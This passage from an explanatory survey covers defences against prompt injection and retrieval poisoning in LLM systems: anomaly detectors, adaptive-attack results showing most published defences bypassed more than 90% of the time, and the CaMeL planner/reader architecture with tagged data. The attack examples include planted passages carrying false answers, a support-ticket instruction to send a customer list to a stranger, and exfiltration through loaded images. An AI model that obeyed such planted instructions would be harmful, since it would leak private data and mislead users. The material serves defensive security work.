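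**Comparing passages.** Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retrieved set, such as odd similarity scores, and make the system decline to answer if they find one. The researchers set the threshold for a false-positive rate of about 1%. One detector stopped 59 of the 60 replies containing the false answer when one of the five passages was planted, but none when all five were, probably because a planted passage only looks unusual beside genuine ones.

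Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues built a system that screens the user's question, marks retrieved text as less trusted when building the prompt, and inspects the answer before delivering it. In 5,080 tests on three models, it reduced the success rate of direct and indirect injections from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these success rates come from fixed sets of attacks, often ones that existed before the defence. A real attacker can study the defence and keep trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published jailbreak and prompt-injection defences against attackers of this kind, using automated searches tailored to each defence and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

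The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of them. The table covers the prompt injection defences that were evaluated by attack success rate. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change only the wording or layout of the prompt, and MELON runs the model a second time to see whether its actions depend on the user's request.

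| Defence | Type | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Close to 0% | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Not given | 71% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Not given | Above 90% |
| MELON | Second run | Not given | 95% |

Most of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while injected instructions appear in its tools' output. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

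The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests could submit text, observe how the defended system responded and try again, with plenty of computing power. Someone who files a support ticket usually doesn't see the answers that other customers receive. The tests also placed the malicious text directly in the tool's output, so it did not have to outrank genuine passages, and changes that help a text get past a model may make it harder to retrieve. The 96% figure therefore does not predict how often an attack on a company's help desk would work.

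Still, attackers can often test their attacks on a private copy of the defence, since Meta SecAlign is an open model and several of the detectors are free to download. The results show that the low published rates depended on which attacks the researchers tried.

Detectors remain useful against careless attackers, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. Most injections planted on the public web reuse a few dozen templates, which a detector should recognise easily. Training may also work better if it keeps adding new attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, the only training that produced real resistance searched for strong attacks against the model at every stage. OpenAI follows a similar idea when it uses its automated attacker in training.

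None of the 12 defences restricted the software around the model, so these results say nothing directly about that approach.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Even if a model can always be fooled, the software around it can deny a fooled model the power to act. Willison proposed such a design in 2023, with one model that plans and another that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into CaMeL in 2025, adding a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on their work, describes how the parts fit together.

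Suppose an employee at the router company asks an agent to send the customer in ticket 812 the address of the nearest repair centre.

1. The planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program: open the ticket, extract the customer's email address, look up the repair centre and send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program one step at a time.
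3. To extract the email address, the interpreter calls the reading model. This model sees the ticket but has no tools, so it can only return a value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a tag that records its sources and who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, such as sending the message, a policy checks the tags on everything involved and allows or refuses the action.

Suppose the ticket contains an instruction to send the company's customer list to a stranger. The reading model may try to follow it, but it cannot send anything, and the program has no step that fetches the list. The planning model never receives the ticket, so the instruction cannot change the plan.

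The attacker could instead use the ticket to make the reading model return the attacker's email address. The plan would then run as written but send the message to the wrong person. Separating the two models does not prevent this, which is why CaMeL adds the tags. The address would be tagged as coming from text written by an outsider, so a policy that accepts recipients only from the company's customer records would block the message.

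This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so wording the injection better doesn't help the attacker. If the interpreter works properly and the policy forbids an action, no text in the ticket can trigger it. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo.

The same tracking would probably have stopped the theft of private keys from the Enron mailbox. The script would have carried a tag from one agent to the next, and a policy could have prevented the agents from running code derived from a stranger's message.

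The guarantee is only as good as the policy. If the policy allows the agent to email anyone, an attacker can still use email to steal data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises the restricted form of Python in which the planner writes its programs. Features such as error handling that changes the order of steps make it hard to prove in advance what information a program might reveal, so the paper suggests a language designed for such proofs. *CaMeLoT* uses temporal logic, a formal way of stating what must or must never happen in a sequence of steps, so that software can check a plan before running it.

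*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to that of an undefended agent. But CaMeL cannot handle some requests at all, because its planner has to write the program without reading the documents. An employee who asks the agent to set up a router according to a guide wants the guide to determine the steps, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. The agent also cannot change course when an email reveals something unexpected, unless the plan allowed for it.

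Policies can also block legitimate actions. For example, a rule that accepts recipients only from customer records would block a reply to a new customer whose address appears only in the ticket. The company could have the employee approve such cases, but people who see many harmless approval requests tend to stop reading them. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules for every tool. A company can avoid much of this work by giving its agents fewer tools, or by not letting one agent both read outside text and see private data. Separating the two removes one of the three conditions for data theft, but it also prevents the agent from doing tasks that need both.

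### Why false answers get through

A customer asks the help desk for the support line's telephone number. The search retrieves a stranger's ticket containing a fraudulent number, the reading model extracts it, and the system displays it. Each step is part of answering the customer's request. No tool is misused and no private data leaves the company, so a policy that restricts actions would not block the answer.

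CaMeL's tags record where a value came from, not whether it is true. A company could add a rule that the system may display telephone numbers only from articles its staff wrote. That would stop this attack, but it depends on the staff's articles being trustworthy, and the company would need a separate rule for every kind of fact that could do harm.

Most of CaMeL's protection doesn't apply to an ordinary RAG chatbot, which has no tools and can only write answers. The exception is when an answer makes the user's software do something, such as load an image from an outside address. EchoLeak stole data that way, and a system that required approval for each link or image could have blocked it.

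Defences against false answers have to compare sources, as voting does, so they need enough genuine passages. Many questions about a company can be answered from only one document in its files. If an attacker adds a second document that disagrees, the vote is 1 to 1. The system can then decline to answer, show both versions with their sources, or trust one author over the other, and only the last gives a single answer.
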